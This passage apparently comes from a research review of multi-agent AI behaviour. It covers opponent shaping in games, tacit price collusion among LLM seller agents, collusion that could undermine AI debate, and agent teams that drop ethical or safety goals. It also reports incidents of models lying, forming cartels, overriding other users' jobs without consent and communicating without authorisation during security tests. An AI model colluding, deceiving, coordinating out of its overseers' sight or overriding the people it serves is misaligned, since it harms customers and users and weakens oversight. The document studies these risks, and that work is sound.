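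Garcia Segura and colleagues report the same problem in the prisoner's dilemma. When they rewarded one agent for the sum of both payoffs and the other for only its own, the equilibrium shifted to the first agent cooperating and the second defecting. In their game, a lone defector gets 4 points and its partner gets 0, while mutual defection gives each agent 1. Against a defector, the first agent is therefore rewarded 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

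Summed rewards are suitable for a team whose members interact only with each other, but not for agents that will meet strangers, because they remove the reason to resist exploitation.

### Steering what another agent learns

Advantage Alignment agents get good results partly by making greed unrewarding. An agent can also shape its partner's learning more directly, as in ShapeLLM, a method by Garcia Segura and colleagues. The shaping agent, or shaper, updates its weights only after its partner has learned from five games of 20 rounds each. The shaper has no access to its partner's weights, but its prompt includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, which gives it indirect evidence of how the partner is changing.

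All the agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and chose each move by writing a single word. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, they played chicken and the stag hunt. In chicken, a driver who goes straight earns a high reward if the other swerves but a large penalty if neither does. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing.

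| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first kept its partner cooperating and then gradually stopped cooperating itself. The partner ended with 0.10 points per round, although it could have guaranteed 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, the partner could have averaged zero by choosing at random. In both games, learning left it worse off than a simple fixed strategy would have. One possible reason is that a model that has nearly stopped trying an action has little chance to discover that the action would now earn more points.

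In the last row, the shaper received 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. It then led its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned nearly three times as much as in mutual defection. The method was the same in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so only the shaper's reward determined whether it helped or exploited its partner.

### What happens in a mixed population

A developer can't assume that other people's agents will shape their partners' learning in ways that benefit those partners. ShapeLLM can harm agents that keep learning from their interactions, and freezing an agent's weights would block it. But a frozen agent's policy stays fixed while its opponents train against it, which is how the small Qwen model learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B. Reciprocity helped against ordinary learners, but Piche and colleagues didn't test their agents against an agent trained to shape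 others' learning.

Their payoffs can show which kinds of agent would do well in a mixed population. Suppose agents meet random partners for Trust-and-Split, and a fraction q of them are Advantage Alignment agents while the rest are greedy. The Advantage Alignment agents earn more when

41.6q + 26.2(1 − q) > 30.0q + 27.5(1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 10%. If developers copied whichever agent earned more, reciprocal agents could spread from a fairly small start. The threshold is imprecise because it depends on the 1.3-point difference between 26.2 and 27.5, and results varied by about that much between runs.

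Agents trained on summed rewards have no such threshold, because greedy agents earn more than they do in any mixture of the two. Agents trained on summed rewards earn 49.9 when paired with each other, but a greedy agent paired with one of them earns 50.6. When the partner is greedy, they earn 10 points less than a greedy agent does. Developers who want to keep such agents would have to control which agents these cooperators interact with.

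### Sellers that keep prices high

Cooperation between agents can also harm others. If two competing sellers both keep their prices high, they gain at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never make an agreement. This risk matters in practice because airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it avoid competition, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, the equilibrium if the firms met only once, was 1.47, and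 a monopolist owning both would have charged 1.92.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The first, which repeated the importance of profit, brought profits close to the monopoly maximum. The second, which mentioned that lower prices sell more goods, led to an average price of 1.69. Most business owners would not read either prompt as an instruction to collude. In a 2026 replication with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the price averaged 1.79 and profits were 22% above the competitive level.

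The agents' notes may be one cause of the high prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.2 or more by which prices exceeded the competitive level.

Similar behaviour appears in other kinds of market. In auctions, agents whose prompt emphasised the benefit of low bids each kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% when the prompt emphasised winning. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them.

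### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Agents can set high prices without having learned to collude. They may misjudge the market or follow a rule such as doubling the cost. Economists usually define a cartel by its enforcement, meaning that a member who cuts its price ends up worse off because the others respond.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller to cut its price for one period in one copy, and comparing the rival's behaviour in the two copies. They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different partners and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the main results, with profits as multiples of the competitive level.

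| Trained against | Profit with a copy of itself | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies of itself | about 1 | almost none | unclear |
| a rival that copies its last price | 1.50 | none | +0.39 |
| a rival that often undercuts | 1.49 | matches it | −0.18 |

Agents in the last two rows charged nearly the same prices, but only those trained against the undercutting rival enforced them. They did so in only four of nine runs, and small price cuts were still profitable. The agents trained against a price-copying rival had learned not to cut prices, but had never had to respond to a rival's cut.

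The model did not learn in any of the runs to start the costly price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival, although this would have paid better than matching the rival. In each of the nine main runs, it tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training data, the model learned them, though mostly in situations like those where they had been forced.

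Before training, the model set prices far above even the monopoly level. Training against copies of itself brought them down to about the competitive level. Piche and colleagues observed the same selfish learning, but here it benefits customers. The evidence for high prices among language models comes mostly from prompted models, and naive training may reduce the problem. Other ways of improving agents may make it worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimised prompts made high prices more stable and that the effect carried over to new markets.

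Tran and Yu also question whether some of the evidence shows that prompted models punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues found that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. But an open model told to care only about current profit showed the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that models are punishing rivals. GPT-5.2 matched a forced price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

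How a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only a summary of past results, and every 25 periods set a range of prices with a probability for each, moved towards competition when they played each other. An auditor who looked only at the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

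### Why collusion threatens debate

Adversarial debate, attacker-defender training and peer monitoring all rely on agents that really compete or report on each other. If the agents hold back, the judge or developer loses out, as customers do when companies collude. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debaters have an incentive to collaborate at the expense of accuracy if their rewards are not zero-sum.

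In a strict constant-sum debate, two debaters can't both gain by holding back, but any other term in the reward can change this. Suppose two equally skilled debaters each win half the time, and a debater that looks hard for the other's errors loses 0.1 points, perhaps because long answers are penalized. If only one of them looks, it wins 80% of the time.

| | B looks for errors | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
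| A looks for errors | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| A doesn't | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The debaters face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual "cooperation" means leaving errors unreported. Naive training would push both debaters to look for errors, which is what the judge needs. Methods that teach reciprocity could instead lead them to leave errors unreported, so a developer who trains the same model to bargain and to debate might weaken the debates.

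Training on verdicts may also fail to end collusion that exists from the start, since it can't reward objections that neither debater raises. Debaters that are copies of one model could collude by accident because they have the same habits, or deliberately if they share a goal that matters more to them than winning.

The verdicts alone wouldn't reveal the problem, since a debate may be calm because there was nothing to criticise. A developer could instead adapt the test used on the sellers by inserting a known error into one debater's argument and checking whether the other reports it. This test covers only errors that the developer knows how to create.

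### From two players to many

Small games have exact benchmarks, so researchers can tell whether agents are cooperating, exploiting each other or playing badly. These games also let researchers see which behaviour a given reward reinforces. But reciprocity is unusually easy with two players, because each can identify who is responsible for a bad result and punish that agent alone.

More players also increase the temptation to cheat. Suppose n sellers of identical goods equally share a monopoly profit of 1 per period. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit once, but a permanent price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the high price is worth 1/(n(1 − γ)) to each seller, so undercutting is more profitable unless γ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

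In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger and mixed groups with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient agents | 22% |
| three patient agents | 36% |
| four patient agents | 11% |
| five patient agents | 3% |
| one patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
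| two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
| two patient, of different sizes (32B and 14B) | 21% |

Prices rose when a third seller was added, then fell with four and five, so even the direction of the effect would have been hard to predict from two-seller results. Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The fall in prices benefits customers, but cooperation this fragile would be a problem for agents trying to preserve a shared resource.

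Agents may also learn conventions that work only with the partner they trained with. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied sellers that used Q-learning, a simpler form of reinforcement learning without a language model. They re-matched sellers from separate training runs and concluded that the high prices were specific to the original pair and had no value outside it. Piche and colleagues always paired trained agents from the same run, so their payoffs don't show whether Advantage Alignment agents from separate runs would cooperate, as the population estimate above assumes.

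## Studies of agent teams doing realistic work

Realistic tasks seldom have the exact payoffs of small games, so studies of agent teams mostly compare a team with a single agent using the same model on the same task. Nearly all of these teams consist of existing models with a prompt for each role, so the differences in results come from how the work is organised rather than from new training.

### Teams that drop the limits on a goal

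*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten required a consulting proposal and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. A model graded each proposal for business value and for compliance with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The other two tasks required software, which the researchers scored by running it.

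In one task, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of agents using the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

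Across the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers left out refusals. Human raters who didn't know the source of the proposals gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The model grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it somewhat exaggerated the difference.

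The teams' higher business scores don't necessarily mean they were more skilled. A refusal earns a low business score, and in the software tasks the two goals conflict by design, so a team can score higher by being less restrained. Without such a conflict, teams can do much worse than a single agent. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that wrote both features.

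The transcripts suggest how the teams lost sight of ethical limits. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as web search did them without considering the proposal's purpose. When an agent raised an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent wrote a fairly balanced program for ranking news articles but still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

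The gap also depends on the model. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, again on scales from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| deciding which patients to treat | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| recommending news | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With OpenAI's models, Shen and colleagues found differences in only some scenarios. A later study by some of the same researchers found large gaps in newer models, although the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest that newer models will solve the problem.

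### A safety goal that nobody owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models. A project manager divided the work among eight coders, who shared a workspace but couldn't message one another.

In one task, the team builds a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000. The test set has 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the average cost in dollars is

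(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

The budget allows treating at most 14 patients, but the safety goal requires treating at least 27, so the agents had to choose between the goals. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. Srinivasan and colleagues use a single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent, so they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

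The other task was to recommend 50 news articles, with one goal for total views and another for keeping out misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or from how a team of the same model behaves on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else to deal with. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen harmful results, and tried to fix them. They then estimated how much higher a single agent's safety score was than a team's, before and after taking these three behaviours into account:

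| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's lead on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| none | 24.1 points |
| testing | 18.4 points |
| testing and seeing harm | 16.8 points |
| testing, seeing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The behaviours account for (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1, or 84%, of the gap. Most of the drop comes in the last step, so attempts to fix the harm seem to have made the biggest difference.

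This doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused 84% of the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned tasks to teams or single agents but didn't assign the behaviours. An agent that was more cautious from the start might both test more and write a safer program. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

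On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Teams rarely noticed the problem. At least one agent saw harmful results in an average of 7% of ordinary team runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap well on the sepsis task but leaves most of it unexplained on the news task.

### Criticism without responsibility

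Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent. They tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. This suggests that agents do not always correct one another's errors, even when they can see them.

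Giving one coder responsibility for safety worked better. This safety lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal and could change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
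| group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. The lead restored testing and repair on the sepsis task, while the specification raised the score without making agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each coder more cautious. The group chat's average gain on the sepsis task came largely from Mythos Preview, but the chat didn't help with Opus 4.6.

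The remedy can also go too far. With Mythos Preview, teams with both a lead and a specification scored about 25 points higher on sepsis than a single agent. But safety and cost conflict in this task, so a higher safety score generally means treating more patients, including some who don't need treatment, and a program that treated everyone would have a perfect safety score.

The consulting tasks gave similar results for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks. An ethics lead with authority over the team was enough to raise the team's score above a single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further.

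The failure of review is limited evidence against adversarial debate. A critic in debate training sees the whole answer and is rewarded for exposing its faults. These reviewers mostly saw one part of a program and gained nothing by objecting, much like the agents in consensus debate that give up right answers to agree with the group. The experiments show that telling models to review work doesn't reliably make them correct each other, but not what reviewers would do after training that rewarded them for finding real faults.

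### One agent for each person

Agents that work for different people also have different instructions. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. They used four simulated settings:

- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers try to merge their changes before a deadline.
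- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room.
- Groups place a shared food order or make a joint booking.

The first two rows of the table show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the displaced patient. Agents in the teams could message each other.

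| Setting | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|
| computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| merging code | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| clinic | 84.3% / 70.5% | 74.2% / 65.3% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team did.

Much of the groups' poor performance came from agents that did nothing, which helped neither their users nor the group. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Loyalty to users could in principle also lower group scores, because an agent that gives up computing time for someone else's more important job improves the group's result but may let down its own user.

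The teams also prioritized poorly. When programmers' agents merged two changes, they merged the more valuable one first in only 19–49% of cases, while a random order would average 50%. A single agent did so in 97–100% of cases.

More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they couldn't send messages and 69.5% when they could. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams usually didn't fail for lack of information. When patients' details arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all the urgent facts for 80% of the patients the team failed to book in time.

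For shared orders, the problem was that agents often acted before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its context by then in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues added a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. When they repeated the Opus 5 runs that had failed, the request survived in 73% of runs with the check and 45.5% without it. Letting only a team leader place the order gave 47.4%, no real improvement, because a leader can also act before reading a message.

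A leader did help with the computing budget, where nobody had been setting priorities. At the clinic, the most effective remedy was instructing agents to book urgent patients on the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent reached without them. Part of the gap between the team and the single agent therefore came from how agents handled bookings, which a better prompt could fix.

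A good result for the group can also hide behaviour that users would object to. In the computing task, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Training agents with the group's score as a shared reward could therefore make them more likely to override other users.

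### How researchers classify failures

Many of these explanations depend on someone reading long transcripts and deciding what went wrong. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to judge whether agents had consented and whether they had made things up, and didn't check those labels against human judgement. A program calculated the scores in the table from records of what the agents did, so those scores don't depend on such labels.

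Cemri and colleagues developed a widely used taxonomy for this work, called MAST, in 2025. Six experts examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The experts compared their labels, revised the definitions and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

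κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94% of the time. This shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the labelled failure caused the bad result, since one run can contain several failures.

Annotators tend to agree less as the categories become finer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators could choose several labels for each failure. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that both annotators chose by the number that at least one chose. This overlap was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. They also found that the main problem was often the failure to correct the first mistake, even after an agent had received a correction or new evidence, rather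 than the mistake itself.

Coding failures automatically is cheaper but can be less stable. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges sometimes disagreed about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions. The share of failures assigned to each type may therefore depend on the judge, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Categories made for one kind of team may also not fit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared an organiser and a workspace. When agents serve different people, the same act can loyally serve one person and fail another. For example, an agent that keeps its user's information private may protect that user but leave the group with a worse plan.

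### Safe agents and unsafe groups

Evidence that doesn't come from simulations is less systematic. Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. For example, someone can divide a harmful project so that each agent's part looks harmless, and a monitor that examines the agents one at a time may miss the harm. Something similar happened in Shen and colleagues' consulting teams, though nobody there divided the work to hide anything.

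In July 2026, OpenAI models coordinated with each other during internal security tests in which they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). The company trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and the models may have carried this habit into settings where communication was forbidden.

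The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Severe unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, but so did complex forms of cheating. The models might also have learned to communicate because it helped them earn rewards. Anderson notes that agents from Anthropic, which probably uses similar training, have also coordinated without permission. Comparing models trained with and without multi-agent tasks would provide stronger evidence than either company's incidents.

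Anderson also describes a case that comes closer to such a comparison. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training together with training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company removed both from Opus 4.8's training, although other changes between models could have contributed.

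### Before joint training

The controlled studies provide little evidence about such training effects, because the researchers prompted their teams and didn't train them together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move beyond prompt-based arrangements. The results may also change with the number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can strengthen or even reverse individual models' biases, and that the effect doesn't grow steadily with group size.

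Joint training could reduce or worsen the observed problems, depending on the reward. Anderson warns that training agents to cooperate may make them defer too readily to a group. Agents rewarded for their apparent individual contribution have a reason to claim credit for others' work or hide their own work from rivals. Rewarding the joint result can also discourage useful work, as when Malenfant's agents stopped checking for dangers because a shortcut raised the team's score.

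The behaviour of prompted teams still matters for training, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what agents sometimes do. On the sepsis task, at least one agent noticed harm in about a quarter of ordinary team runs, so a reward for reporting it would have examples to reinforce. On the news task, no ordinary team using Mythos Preview noticed any harm, so such a reward would have had no effect until something else, such as a safety lead, got an agent to look for it.
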